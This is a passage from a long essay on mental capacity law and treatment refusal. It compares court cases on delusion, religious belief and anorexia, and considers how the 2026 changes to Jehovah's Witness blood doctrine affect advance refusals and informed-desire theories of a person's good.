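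Two cases from 2025 show how judges have applied the ruling since. The Court of Protection heard an appeal about CT, a man in his fifties with a childhood brain injury who had at first wanted to leave hospital and live on the streets. A judge had found that he lacked capacity because he could not weigh the effects of his mental impairments. Mrs Justice Theis allowed the appeal. She reasoned that if patients had to recognise their impairments to be competent, people with impairments would almost inevitably fail the test. She held that insight into one's condition is a clinical concept and not part of the legal test, and warned assessors against "pathologising disagreements". Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, insight and professional cultures* (2025) calls the case a companion piece to *Thirumalesh*. By the same reasoning, Miriam's doctor could not require her to admit her mistake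 before accepting that she was competent.

The other case, the Court of Protection's *St George’s University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v MN*, involved a 54-year-old man with chronic paranoid schizophrenia who needed urgent tests for cancer. MN is reported as saying that he did not believe he had cancer, that he was likely to be kidnapped, and that he did not want to die at all. Mr Justice Peel authorised the tests in July 2025, according to Solicitors Journal's *Court of Protection grants medical treatment authorisation despite patient's objections*. Both MN and Sudiksha rejected what their doctors told them about a deadly illness, but only MN had a psychotic illness that could explain why.

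### Appreciation in American law

American assessors look for appreciation, the ability to see that medical information applies to one's own case, which is closer to a test of belief. *Of Blood Transfusions and Feeding Tubes*, a philosophical paper on refusals by people with anorexia, gives the example of patients who lack appreciation because they deny having schizophrenia, though they know what it is and agree that it needs treatment. The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool, a widely used interview, measures appreciation alongside understanding, reasoning and the ability to express a choice.

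The psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, who helped develop the tool, did not want doctors to treat every disagreement as a failure of appreciation. In *Assessing Competence to Consent to Treatment* (1998), they proposed that a false belief disqualifies a patient only if it is substantially irrational, unrealistic or a considerable distortion of reality; it results from impaired thinking or emotion; and it is relevant to the treatment decision.

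C's belief in his medical career would fail the last condition. A Witness's belief about blood is relevant to her decision, and an outsider may well call it unrealistic, but she will normally have learned it from her family or congregation. She keeps her capacity unless an impairment also explains why she holds the belief. The impairment condition therefore protects her in much the same way as the second step of the English test.

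In two American cases from 1978, elderly women with gangrene refused amputation. The cases illustrate the difference between a patient who makes an unwelcome choice and one who cannot face the facts. In *Lane v. Candura*, Rosaria Candura, a 77-year-old widow in Massachusetts, wavered before refusing, and her daughter asked a court for authority to consent on her behalf. Mrs Candura was sometimes confused, but she did not want to live as an invalid or burden her children, she doubted that the operation would cure her, and she did not fear death. The Appeals Court thought her decision unfortunate but upheld her right to make it, because she understood that refusing would probably kill her.

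Mary Northern, aged 72, had frostbitten feet that had turned black. In *Department of Human Services v. Northern*, the Tennessee Court of Appeals found her intelligent and lucid on other subjects, but she insisted that her feet were only dirty and would recover. She wanted to live and to keep her feet, and would not say which mattered more if she could not have both. The judges said they would have honoured her refusal, however unreasonable, if she had shown that she understood her condition. They authorised the amputation, but she died a few months later without having it.

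Candura disputed whether life after the operation would be worth having, while Northern denied something she could have seen by looking at her feet. Sudiksha's case falls somewhere between theirs, because she disputed a forecast, and doctors' forecasts are sometimes wrong, as her own doctors' had been. Roberts herself said that a court should be more careful about finding that a patient lacks capacity when the fact the patient disbelieves is less certain. That advice still seems sound, even though her decision was overturned on appeal.

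### Religion and delusion

A physical examination cannot confirm a belief about God or evil, so religious cases need another way to distinguish conviction from illness. In *NHS Trust v T* (2004), a woman with borderline personality disorder repeatedly drew her own blood until she was dangerously anaemic, and she signed a refusal of further transfusions. She believed that her blood was evil and that clean donor blood would become evil when it mixed with hers, so each transfusion increased the evil inside her. Mr Justice Charles held that she lacked capacity, relying on a distinction in *Re MB* between an irrational decision and a misperception of reality, such as thinking that blood is poisoned because it is red.

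Like a Jehovah's Witness, Ms T held a belief about the spiritual meaning of blood that science could not test, and drew a sensible conclusion from it. The court could not distinguish the two by deciding that God forbids transfusions. The obvious difference is that many people share the Witness's belief and nobody shared Ms T's.

The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis relies on that difference. It excludes from its definition of delusion any belief that other members of a person's culture ordinarily accept, such as an article of religious faith. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, objects that popularity does not make a demonstrably false belief sane. He is right, and the definition could also count a religious founder's beliefs as delusions until other people adopted them. But whether others share a belief is still useful evidence about its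 cause. If a person learned something from people she trusts, an assessor can explain her belief without assuming she is ill. Dr Mynors-Wallis said something similar about Sudiksha. He accepted that her beliefs were false but did not call them delusions, because they came from or coincided with the views of people she loved.

*Nottinghamshire Healthcare NHS Trust v RC* (2014) tested this approach because RC had both a mental disorder and a recognised religion. He was a prisoner with a personality disorder who had seriously injured himself by cutting an artery, and he refused a blood transfusion because he was a Jehovah's Witness. Mr Justice Mostyn held that RC had capacity, and thought it would be extraordinary if an "iron tenet of an accepted religion" could put a person's capacity in doubt. He urged caution in asking whether a believer can weigh a religious prohibition, since many believers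 think such a prohibition outweighs everything else. Mental health law might have allowed doctors to transfuse RC without his consent, because his wounds resulted from his disorder. His psychiatrist had decided not to use that power, and Mostyn approved.

RC and Ms T had both lost blood by harming themselves, and both had personality disorders. Mostyn's phrase "accepted religion" suggests that RC's refusal was upheld partly because his belief was respectable. If so, the law favours established faiths. A better defence of the two rulings is that RC's disorder explained why he cut himself but not why he refused blood. Thousands of Jehovah's Witnesses without a disorder refuse it for the same reason, whereas Ms T's disorder was the most likely source of her belief.

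A court can find that a patient lacks capacity and still decline to override their refusal. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), Mr B, a 73-year-old man with a long-standing psychotic illness, refused an amputation that he needed to survive. He heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary, and said the angels had told him he was going to heaven. Mr Justice Peter Jackson, who visited him in hospital, found that he lacked capacity but refused to authorise the operation. The judge thought that Mr B's beliefs were inseparable from who he was.

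The judge decided what was best for Mr B as he was, delusions included, rather than trying to estimate what he would have wanted without them. Miriam is competent and Mr B was not, so it would be strange to give her convictions less weight than his.

### A Witness and a patient with anorexia

Critics who call the law inconsistent most often compare a Jehovah's Witness with a patient who has anorexia. Pugh describes Jack, a Witness who will die without a transfusion after a car accident, and Keira, who has severe and long-standing anorexia and refuses to eat even though she understands that this may kill her. Many people think that Jack can validly refuse and that Keira can't.

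The Mental Capacity Act makes that result easy to reach, because only Keira has an obvious impairment. Pugh doubts that this difference can justify the result. He thinks that if a person lacks an ability she needs to make her own decision, it matters little to her autonomy whether illness or something else took it away.

*Of Blood Transfusions and Feeding Tubes* goes further and argues that every proposed difference between the starving patient and the Witness either applies equally to the Witness or is a bad reason to override anyone's refusal. Falsity cannot be the difference, since many people think the Witness's belief is false too. A refusal can also be valid when an illness caused the belief behind it. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder who dreads dirty dish towels may still forbid her partner to touch her with one, even though exposure might help her recover. A demonstrably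 false belief, such as a starving patient's belief that she is fat, is not a sufficient reason either. If it were, doctors could force chemotherapy on a woman who wrongly thought it would drive her insane.

The paper also cites research in which patients with anorexia took the MacArthur interview, and their median score was the maximum for both understanding and appreciation of their illness. These scores show that the diagnosis alone does not prove incapacity, but they don't show that every patient can decide. In one study of ten patients, two did not fully appreciate that they had the disorder. One patient said that only very thin people die of it, and that she was too fat to be at risk. The paper accepts that someone so mistaken about her own body is not competent.

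The paper's least persuasive reply concerns patients who defeat their own purposes. It points out that Jehovah's Witnesses do not want to die either. But a Witness gives up her life for something she values more. UK Human Rights Blog's *Court of Protection* (2025) describes a different case, that of Patricia, a 25-year-old who had lived with anorexia since childhood and whose body mass index had fallen as low as 7. She said she wanted to live and to travel, yet she persistently refused to eat enough to stay alive. Other patients say they would rather die thin than live fat, and their choice is closer in form to the Witness's. Courts therefore cannot rely on the diagnosis alone and have to look at what each patient values.

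Pugh uses an account of rationality to try to justify the common judgment about Jack and Keira. He asks whether a patient's beliefs respond to evidence and whether she does what she herself thinks she has reason to do. He rejects Lord Donaldson's view that a patient may refuse for no reason at all. But Pugh does not require a patient to share her doctor's values, and he thinks an odd decision should prompt questions about her reasons but does not settle whether she is competent.

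Jack clearly acts on his own reasons, since he thinks a transfusion would deprive him of eternal bliss. But his belief may not respond to evidence. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Richard Momeyer conclude that Jehovah's Witnesses' refusals are not autonomous for this reason, though they would still not treat Witnesses by force. The philosopher Adrienne Martin argues that standard medical practice implies that Witnesses lack capacity, but that doctors should respect their autonomy anyway.

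Pugh replies that religious faith can differ from ordinary belief. People cannot simply decide to believe something, because belief aims at the truth, but they may be able to decide to have faith, adopting an assumption they cannot prove as part of a way of life they value. Pugh compares such a Witness to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast, giving up some of his freedom to serve a larger goal. On this view, Jack must recognise that he lacks the evidence that would justify belief, and must have a reason for his commitment. A person with a delusion usually lacks that insight. Jack's commitment should also show in the rest of his life, and his refusal would be less convincing if he ignored everything else that Witnesses teach.

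Pugh judges capacity in anorexia case by case. If Keira thinks she is overweight while she is starving, there is a strong case that she lacks capacity, because she misunderstands her own condition. If she knows the facts but cares more about being thin than about living, he does not think calling her values pathological is enough to show that she lacks capacity. Doctors already count those values as symptoms when they diagnose the illness, so the argument is circular. He also rejects the Code of Practice's explanation that a compulsion not to eat may be too strong to ignore. A woman who had one mild headache a year would refuse brain surgery that killed nine in ten patients, and her reasons would also be too strong to ignore, but nobody would call her incompetent. To show that Keira lacks capacity when she knows the facts, someone would have to explain how the illness distorts what she takes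 to be her reasons.

Pugh's account of anorexia is more persuasive than his account of faith. Many devout Witnesses would deny that they lack evidence. They cite Genesis and Acts and argue about what the words mean. His theory gives the clearest protection to a believer who admits that her faith goes beyond the evidence, and less to one who thinks the Bible plainly proves her right. That seems the wrong way round for a theory meant to explain why Witnesses may refuse. *Of Blood Transfusions and Feeding Tubes* also denies that people choose their religious beliefs, and if most Witnesses do not choose theirs, Pugh's theory covers few of them. The law has a simpler reason to protect both kinds of believer, since neither has an impairment that makes her unable to decide.

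### Miriam's capacity

In none of versions A to D would Miriam's false belief by itself remove her capacity.

Version A comes closest, because medical trials have shown that she is wrong about dementia. Suppose her doctor explains the trials and she still does not believe them. After *Thirumalesh*, her disbelief is some evidence that she cannot understand or weigh the information, and the doctor should find out the reason for it. She may have watched her mother develop dementia after a treatment that doctors had called safe. That would be a poor but ordinary reason to reject good trials. If she thought the doctor was using the drug to give her dementia and silence her, he would have grounds to suspect a psychotic illness. Even then, he would have to show that the illness had left her unable to make this decision.

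In version B, Miriam is wrong about her church. Her mistake may cast doubt on whether she has the information she needs, but people often misunderstand their own institutions without being ill. If she could not follow a simple letter from her bishop, that might suggest a wider difficulty. Refusing to believe the letter would be much weaker evidence of that, especially if she had reason to distrust the bishop.

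If Miriam belongs to an established religion and has believed its teaching for years, Version C is the easiest of the four to decide. Her doctor should look more closely if she first heard God forbid the treatment last week, after several nights without sleep. Her belief might have the same content in both situations, but in the second there would be more evidence that an illness had produced it.

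In version D, Miriam thinks the treated person would be someone else. Some psychiatric illnesses make people feel that they have died or that impostors have replaced their relatives, so a careful assessor might ask how she came to her view. But philosophers have argued for centuries about what makes someone the same person over time. A patient who takes a side in that argument and acts on her view is using the information about her treatment.

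To judge whether Miriam could decide, an AI that knew all four beliefs were false would still need evidence about how she reached and kept her belief, and whether she could consider that she might be wrong. The AI's greater knowledge could even make her disbelief weaker evidence that she cannot decide. Mary Northern could check what she was told by looking at her feet, but Miriam might have no way to check what an AI told her about God or the self, and a healthy person could reasonably doubt it.

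## Misinformation, changed doctrine and refusals made in advance

Lord Donaldson held in *Re T* that a patient needs no good reason for refusing treatment. He and his colleagues still let doctors give Miss T the blood she had refused, because they doubted that she had known what she was refusing or that the decision was really hers, not because they objected to her reasons.

### What the hospital told Miss T

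Miss T was 20 and 34 weeks pregnant when she had a road accident in July 1992. Her mother was a devout Jehovah's Witness, her father opposed the religion, and she had never joined it. A few days after the accident she went into hospital with a serious chest infection, and doctors gave her pethidine, a strong painkiller. Nobody had mentioned a transfusion, but after spending time alone with her mother, Miss T told a nurse that she didn't want one. She said she had once belonged to a sect that considered transfusions a sin and still held some of its beliefs.

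She then went into labour, and doctors decided to deliver the baby by caesarean. She repeated her refusal and asked whether there was a substitute for blood. The staff told her that there was, and that women seldom needed a transfusion after a caesarean. She signed a refusal form, but nobody read it to her or explained that she might need blood to stay alive.

The baby was stillborn. Miss T got worse, and doctors sedated her and put her on a ventilator. The anaesthetist wanted to give her blood but thought the form prevented him. Her father and her boyfriend went to court, where Mr Justice Ward authorised the transfusion. Ward later held that she had been competent and had made up her own mind. But he held that her refusal did not cover the emergency that followed, because the staff had given her a false sense of security.

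The Court of Appeal upheld the result on broader grounds. The judges doubted that a woman so ill and so heavily medicated had been fit to decide, and they thought her mother had overborne her will. Lord Donaldson accepted that relatives may try to persuade a patient, even strongly, as long as she still decides for herself and is not refusing only for a quiet life or to please someone else. He thought a patient who was tired, in pain or drugged would find persuasion harder to resist, especially religious arguments from a parent.

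Lord Donaldson also said that a patient must know in broad terms what the treatment is and what it would do. If staff misinform her, even innocently, or withhold information she has asked for, her refusal may not count. In *Re T*, the effect of misinformation is hard to isolate because Miss T was also ill, sedated and under pressure. But her question about substitutes suggests that the answer mattered to her, and the answer she got was much too reassuring.

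A defective refusal does not count as consent. Miss T's doctors could treat her because she needed blood urgently and nobody could ask her again. If she had been awake and able to decide, they would have had to give her better information and wait for her answer.

### Cindy Werth and the danger she had not foreseen

In *Werth v. Taylor* (1991), the Michigan Court of Appeals set aside a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood transfusions, although nobody questioned her faith. Cindy Werth was expecting twins and signed the refusal form when she registered at the hospital, about two months before the birth. After the delivery she bled from the womb and agreed to a minor operation to stop it. She kept bleeding under general anaesthetic, and the anaesthetist, Michael Taylor, ordered red cells. When a colleague reminded him that she was a Witness, he replied, in effect, that she needed the blood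 anyway.

She and her husband sued him for battery and lost. The judges reasoned that she had refused blood before her life was in danger, when death did not seem a real possibility, so her refusal was neither informed nor contemporaneous. They held that, in an emergency, only a contemporaneous refusal by a fully informed and competent adult could make the transfusion a battery.

The ruling is hard to defend. A patient under anaesthetic can't refuse anything, so a Witness in Michigan would have had almost no way to refuse blood when she was most likely to need it. Only a year earlier in Ontario, Dr Shulman had used much the same argument as the Michigan judges against Mrs Malette's card, and lost. The judges also gave too little weight to the possibility that Mrs Werth would have refused blood despite the danger, since her religion forbade transfusions even to save life. A warning that she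 might die would have given Miss T important information about her choice, but a committed Witness has usually considered that possibility already.

### Mistakes about the treatment and convictions about what is right

Both courts were concerned with facts about the treatment, such as what else might work and how likely the patient was to die without it. Neither court set a refusal aside on the ground that God does not object to transfusions. Doctors know more than their patients about medical facts and have a duty to share them. Most patients want to get those facts right, so correcting a mistake helps them do what they were already trying to do. A moral or religious conviction that a treatment is wrong is different, because doctors have no special knowledge of that subject and the patient has not asked for their opinion on it.

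The distinction matters most before anyone has explained the facts. If the Miriam who fears dementia got the idea from a misprinted leaflet, her refusal is poorly informed. It is no longer poorly informed once her doctor has explained the trials and she has understood them, even if she still disagrees.

Miriam's belief that her church forbids the treatment concerns a fact that anyone can check. It is neither a medical error nor quite a conviction about what is right. She means to follow her church's actual teaching, so she would presumably want to know if she had it wrong. Little law addresses mistakes of this kind, and the best guide is the legal rules on refusals that patients make in advance.

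### When an advance decision lapses

Under the Mental Capacity Act, an adult with capacity can make an advance decision to refuse a treatment if she later becomes unable to decide. To refuse life-sustaining treatment this way, she must put the decision in writing, sign it before a witness who also signs, and state that it applies even if her life is at risk. A valid and applicable advance decision has the same force as a refusal made at the time of treatment, and her doctors do not consider what would be best for her.

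Under section 25 of the Act, an advance decision stops being valid if she withdraws it while she has capacity, or if she later signs a lasting power of attorney that gives someone else legal authority to decide about the same treatment. It also stops being valid if she has "done anything else clearly inconsistent" with its remaining her fixed decision. A valid decision still does not apply if the treatment or the situation differs from what she specified, or if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances exist which she did not anticipate and which would have affected her decision if she had.

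The rule about unforeseen circumstances requires doctors to estimate what a person would have decided if she had known something she did not know. So Parliament has put a limited kind of extrapolated preference into the law on refusal. Doctors may make this estimate only when the patient has lost capacity, so they can never use it to contradict a competent person. They imagine her knowing about one particular circumstance and leave her values and religion unchanged. If they conclude that her refusal no longer applies, someone must still decide whether treatment is in her best interests, taking her past wishes and beliefs into account.

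A new drug without the side effect a patient feared would be a typical unforeseen circumstance. The possible falsity of a Jehovah's Witness's religion should not count as one, because she expected that she might one day be bleeding to death in front of a doctor who thought it was false, and she signed the card for exactly that situation. A sceptical doctor could argue that, if no God forbids transfusions, she failed to anticipate that fact and would have decided differently had she known it. But then no Witness's refusal would ever bind an atheist, and Parliament would have achieved very little by letting people refuse treatment in advance for religious reasons.

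### A change of faith

Two years before Parliament passed the Act, Mr Justice Munby had to decide whether an advance refusal remained valid if the patient had since given up the faith it was based on. *HE v. A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003) concerned a 24-year-old woman, AE, with a Muslim father and a mother who had brought her up as a Jehovah's Witness. In 2001 AE signed a directive refusing blood, which was to remain in force until she revoked it in writing. By 2003 she was gravely ill and could no longer decide for herself. Her father told the court that she was engaged to a Muslim man, had promised to return to Islam and had stopped going to Witness meetings.

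Munby held that her refusal had been based entirely on her faith and no longer applied once she left it. The clause about revoking it in writing made no difference, because people cannot sign away their freedom to change their minds. He thought that anyone who disputes a directive must point to some evidence against it, but that judges should resolve a real doubt in favour of preserving life. He only had to find out what AE now believed, so he did not need to decide whether Muslims or Jehovah's Witnesses were right about blood.

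Mr Justice Poole heard a harder case, *Re PW* (2021), by telephone shortly before midnight. University Hospitals Birmingham, an NHS trust, wanted to transfuse Mrs W, an 80-year-old Jehovah's Witness with Alzheimer's disease and an ulcerated stomach tumour. Her haemoglobin had fallen to about 5 grams per decilitre, when the normal range is 12 to 15. With blood and further treatment, she might live another five to ten years. In 2001 she had signed an advance directive refusing other people's blood and its main components "no matter what the consequences", and everyone agreed that she had made it properly.

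The trust argued that she had since acted inconsistently with the directive. In 2020 she had given her four children, who were hostile to her religion, a lasting power of attorney over her health. She left no instructions about blood and never told them about the directive. Earlier in 2021 she had made hospital staff remove a mistaken do-not-resuscitate notice from her records. On the afternoon before the hearing, a geriatrician asked whether she would have a transfusion if it would save her life. She said she would, if the blood was free from disease. Half an hour later she told him she would not, and when he warned her that she would die, she replied, "In that case, I'll die." She added that she had made her peace with Jehovah.

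Poole found that she lacked capacity, but held that a person without capacity can still do something inconsistent with an advance decision, including by speaking. He agreed with the geriatrician's view that she had been thinking when she accepted blood but reciting when she refused it. Based on her remarks, together with the power of attorney and the removal of the notice, he ruled that the directive was no longer valid and authorised the transfusion.

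The evidence looks thinner than the ruling suggests. A Jehovah's Witness can want doctors to restart her heart and still refuse blood, as most Witnesses do. Mrs W had expressly withheld authority over life-sustaining treatment from her children, as one would expect if she still meant her directive. An old woman's account of her faith may sound recited because she has repeated it for decades. Poole's reading of section 25 is also lopsided. Mrs W could not validly withdraw her directive after losing capacity, but a remark she made without capacity could help to defeat it. He argued that close scrutiny protected her autonomy, because a refusal that is no longer hers does not express it.

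Poole concluded from what she had said and done that, if she had capacity, she would no longer hold firmly to the Witnesses' teaching on blood. He did not suggest that she would drop the teaching because it was false.

### The two changes of 2026

AE had left her religion, and Poole thought Mrs W had drifted from hers. In 2026, by contrast, the leaders of the Jehovah's Witnesses changed the rule while millions of members kept their faith.

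In its first announcement, on 20 March, the Governing Body, which sets the denomination's doctrine, said members could now decide for themselves whether to have their own blood taken, stored and returned to them, for example during planned surgery. An Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal, *Jehovah's Witnesses ease policy on transfusions*, contrasts this with a 2000 statement in *The Watchtower* that storing one's own blood "conflicts with God's law". The leaders had long accepted dialysis, in which a machine takes blood out and quickly returns it, but not storage. They called the new position a clarification.

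Gerrit Lösch, a member of the Governing Body, gave the reasoning in a video. According to an unofficial transcript, *Excerpt of Transcript of GB Update #2, 2026 on stored blood*, he reaffirmed the command to abstain from blood but said that the Bible does not comment on the medical use of a person's own blood, so each Christian must decide. Many former members asked why the same argument did not apply to other people's blood, since the Bible does not comment on its medical use either. One of them, Mitch Melin, told the Associated Press that the change would not help a Witness who bled heavily in an emergency, or a child who needed repeated transfusions for cancer.

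Six months later, on 18 September, the leaders made much of the change the critics had wanted by leaving donated red cells, white cells, platelets and plasma to each member's conscience. In their press release, the Jehovah's Witnesses explained that they had extended the reasoning behind their earlier decisions on blood fractions and a patient's own blood to these four main components. Members may also donate blood if it will be separated into components. The leaders still reject whole blood, citing the command in Acts. They did not explain why that command covers whole blood but not the red cells that make up nearly half of it.

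The exception is smaller in practice than it sounds because hospitals give most patients the component they need, not whole blood, as Mehta points out in *Jehovah’s Witnesses just gutted their deadly blood transfusion policy* (2026). He expects the change to prevent deaths, and asks how many people died because the same leaders had insisted on the ban. Humanists UK also calls the change significant in *Jehovah’s Witnesses to allow almost all blood transfusions* (2026). Escandon and Wolfe, in Bioethics Today, warn against overstating it, since the Witnesses have kept their teaching on blood and moved from a central ban to something closer to individual choice.

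Members may also find it easier to choose freely. Melin said in March that those who defied the policy could be shunned. According to the September press release, congregations will not get involved in these decisions. AJWRB, the reform group, says the leaders have also told members not to judge one another over their choices, and that members usually need not discuss them with anyone except the healthcare agents named in their directives. It is too early to know whether congregations will behave that way.

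### Advice on older refusal cards

Many Witnesses carry a card or directive that they signed under the old rule, often with wording that leaves little room for interpretation. Mrs W's form listed red cells, white cells, platelets and plasma by name. It gave two grounds for refusing them, her religious convictions and her wish to avoid the medical hazards of transfusion, and a change of doctrine affects only the first.

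AJWRB gives the fullest advice on such documents in a guide for clinicians, which it revised the day after the September announcement. The guide says that the new policy does not automatically invalidate an old directive, and that "religious permission and patient consent are separate questions." It advises clinicians to ask a competent patient which components she accepts, in private where possible, and to record each answer. If she is not competent, it advises them to consider what the document refuses, when she signed it, whether she later said anything different, and whether someone who knows her values can help. AJWRB campaigned against the old ban, which makes its view that old directives may still bind more persuasive.

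Professional bodies and hospitals have been slower to respond. *Jehovah’s Witnesses to Permit Autologous Blood Transfusion* (2026), a short notice from the transfusion medicine association AABB, reported the March change and the continuing ban on other people's blood. The summary of the Association of Anaesthetists' guideline *Anaesthesia and peri-operative care for Jehovah’s Witnesses and patients who refuse blood* still describes Witnesses as refusing red cells, plasma and platelets, though the guideline is due for review in 2026.

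Some older hospital guidance remains useful because it was never tied to one doctrine. NHS Scotland's *People Who Abstain From Blood and Blood Products* tells doctors to respect a competent refusal in an emergency if there is robust evidence of it, such as an advance directive. Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust, in an emergency flowchart, tells staff to call the legal team and ask relatives whether the patient's wishes have changed, but reminds them that relatives cannot consent or refuse for an adult. Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals, by contrast, described the "No Blood" card that most Witnesses carry as an absolute refusal, and a nurse who learned that description may, out of habit, not think to ask a conscious patient whether the refusal is still absolute.

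### Four Witnesses who refuse red cells

Four English patients, Anna, Ben, Clara and David, show how the change affects the law. All are Jehovah's Witnesses who need red cells to survive and have refused them. Anna, Ben and David are awake and competent.

Anna has read the September announcement and still refuses, and her doctors must respect that. The leaders have told her to consult her conscience, and she has done so. Her doctors should ask about platelets and plasma separately, since she may accept those, but they cannot treat her church's permission as her consent.

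Ben has not heard about the change and says he refuses because his religion forbids red cells. His doctor should tell him about it and show him the denomination's own announcement. English doctors have a duty to explain the material risks of a treatment and the reasonable alternatives, and it is not obvious that this duty includes news about a patient's religion. But the information is easy to give and might save his life, so a doctor who knew it and kept quiet would be hard to excuse. If his family is in the room, the doctor should also try to speak to him alone, in case they are pressuring him to refuse, which was a concern of the judges in *Re T*.

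If nobody tells Ben, his refusal probably still binds. He knows what red cells are and what will happen without them, which is the information the law requires. Lord Donaldson's remarks about misinformation concerned what hospital staff tell a patient about treatment, and the staff treating Ben have told him nothing false. Even if a court thought his refusal defective, his doctors could not simply transfuse him, because he is awake and they can ask him again.

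Clara is unconscious and carries a properly witnessed card from 2019 that refuses red cells even if her life is at risk. She has done nothing inconsistent with it, so the reasoning in *Re PW* does not apply. Unlike AE, she has not left her faith. Her doctors would have to rely on the rule about unforeseen circumstances. They could argue that she did not anticipate the new doctrine and that it would have affected her decision.

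Whether they are right depends on Clara's own views. If she told her sister in October that she would still never take blood, the card is binding. If she said that she was relieved and meant to get a new card, it probably isn't. Keeping the old card is only weak evidence that she still refused blood, because AJWRB reports that the denomination had announced a revised directive but not yet made it available. If she has had dementia since 2024, she could not have reconsidered the card in light of the new rule, and her doctors would need to ask people who knew her whether she refused blood out of obedience or because she was convinced that taking it was wrong.

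If nobody can say, the law favours keeping Clara alive. Doctors who give her blood are not liable unless they are satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal exists, and they may give life-sustaining treatment while they ask a court to decide. Under *Pindo Mulla*, doctors may also protect life when they cannot resolve a real doubt by making enquiries. The new doctrine gives Clara's doctors good reason to enquire whether she would accept, but not to assume that she would. It gives them no new ground for giving her whole blood, because her religion still forbids it.

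David has read the announcement and thinks the leaders are mistaken. He believes that the apostles forbade red cells in the first century and that no committee in New York can permit them now. His refusal binds his doctors as firmly as Anna's does. As in *Thomas v. Review Board*, no court would need to decide whether he or his leaders read the Bible correctly. David's case exposes a weakness in Mr Justice Mostyn's phrase about an "iron tenet of an accepted religion", because David's competence did not change when the refusal of red cells stopped being such a tenet in September.

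### Miriam's church

In version B, Miriam refuses the treatment because she thinks her church forbids it, so she is in Ben's position. Her doctor should show her what the church teaches. If she then accepts, the conflict is resolved. If she still refuses, the church's rule was not her only reason, or like David she trusts her own reading of her religion more than her bishop's. In either case the doctor must accept her answer.

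Miriam might instead have written her refusal down, given her church's rule as her only reason, and then lost capacity. The legal rule about unforeseen circumstances was not obviously designed for someone who was wrong about her church from the start. But a court could extend it to her mistake more easily than to a mistaken belief about God, because anyone can check what a church teaches and she has said in writing that her decision depended on it. An AI would have little advantage over her doctor, since both could read the church's published rules. It would still have to find out whether she had any other reason, which it could not learn from those rules.

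### Whether the old refusals were the patients' own

Mehta's question about earlier deaths raises a broader doubt. If the leaders now think the Bible does not settle the matter, perhaps the Witnesses who died refusing red cells were acting on someone else's mistake, and their refusals were never truly their own.

The leaders' reasoning implies that there was a mistake. The Bible does not mention stored blood, so if that leaves the choice to conscience in 2026, it also did in 2000. But a decision can rest on a mistake, even someone else's, and still belong to the person who made it. Many women gave up hormone replacement therapy after alarming trial results in 2002. Doctors have since become less worried about the risks for younger women, and some who stopped might have done better to continue. That doesn't mean that their doctors had decided for them, or that someone should have given them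 the hormones by force.

Many Witnesses deferred to the Governing Body because they believed Christ had appointed it. Their deference was part of their religion, and it could be as much their own as a patient's trust in her cardiologist is hers. Some of them would have accepted red cells if the Governing Body had allowed it. Their refusals therefore depended on a belief, as people's choices normally do.

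Another problem with this doubt is that a later announcement cannot change what a patient thought when she signed her card. If it could, and the Governing Body restored the ban in 2030, the refusals of 2019 would become authentic again, and Witnesses who had accepted red cells in the meantime would turn out not to have consented.

Some of the old refusals were probably not made freely. A Witness who privately thought transfusions harmless, but refused one because her family would have shunned her, may have been under the kind of pressure that worried Lord Donaldson. Evidence of that pressure would come from her own circumstances, including who was in the room and what she said after they left. She might have been under the same pressure even if the doctrine had been true.

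Rosa Pindo Mulla's religion would now let her decide whether to accept red cells. That doesn't mean she would have accepted them, and nobody in the operating theatre had asked her in 2018.

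## What a person would want if better informed

Judges try to establish what a patient decided given the beliefs she had. Many philosophers think that what is good for her depends instead on what she would want if she knew the facts and thought clearly about them. These theories are called informed-desire accounts.

Informed-desire accounts, which base a person's good on what she would want if better informed, are appealing partly because they measure her life by her own standards. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the underlying intuition that the goals by which we measure someone's success should not be completely alien to her. But people also want things that turn out badly. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would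 be unhappy. An informed-desire account explains why the marriage would be bad for her without appealing to anyone else's values. *On the limits of idealized values* adds that people already think along these lines when they ask themselves how they would feel if they understood a situation better.

### Brandt's facts and Railton's adviser

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing a desire by having the person bring the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, at moments when they could affect what she wants. Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it would fade. He called the process cognitive psychotherapy, although it needs no therapist and relies only on information, without pressure. In version A, Miriam would study the trial results and picture the treated patients, still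 lucid at a hundred, until her fear wore off or it was clear that it never would.

Brandt limited the information to what was publicly available, chiefly the accepted science of the person's own time. *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's outline of the debate, reports Don Loeb's objection that this restriction makes a person's good depend implausibly on when she lives. The restriction matters a great deal for religion because no science establishes whether God forbids transfusions. A Witness could therefore complete Brandt's process with her faith intact and still refuse a transfusion.

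In 1986 Peter Railton, another American philosopher, proposed treating the informed person as an adviser, because her needs may differ from those of the uninformed person. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and has to look up the times. A version of her who knew everything would not want to look them up. Railton's adviser knows everything about herself and her circumstances, makes no mistakes in reasoning, and considers the actual person's situation. The actual person's good is whatever this adviser would want her to want. This also avoids a problem that Shemmer describes in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011). A labourer's informed self might have studied mathematics and come to love difficult proofs, but that doesn't mean the labourer should spend his evenings on them.

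Brandt's test and Railton's can give different results for the same patient. Suppose that in version D, Miriam would in fact still be the same person after the treatment. If she absorbed the arguments for this, as in Brandt's process, her reluctance might disappear. Railton's adviser, however, would consider a Miriam who has not absorbed them. The adviser might foresee that after the treatment this Miriam would remain convinced that the original Miriam had died and that she was an impostor, and might hope for her sake that she refuses.

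Both theories concern what is good for a person, not how others should treat her. Someone can agree with Railton that a smoker would be better off without cigarettes and still think nobody may take them away. Neither theory settles whether an informed desire can ever outweigh an actual refusal.

### Current, best and ideal desires

In 2007 the legal scholar John Coggon distinguished three kinds of desire a patient might act on. Her current desire is what she wants at the moment, without further reflection. Her best desire is what she wants overall, given her own settled values, even if she feels differently at the moment. Her ideal desire is what she ought to want by some supposedly objective standard, whether or not she accepts that standard.

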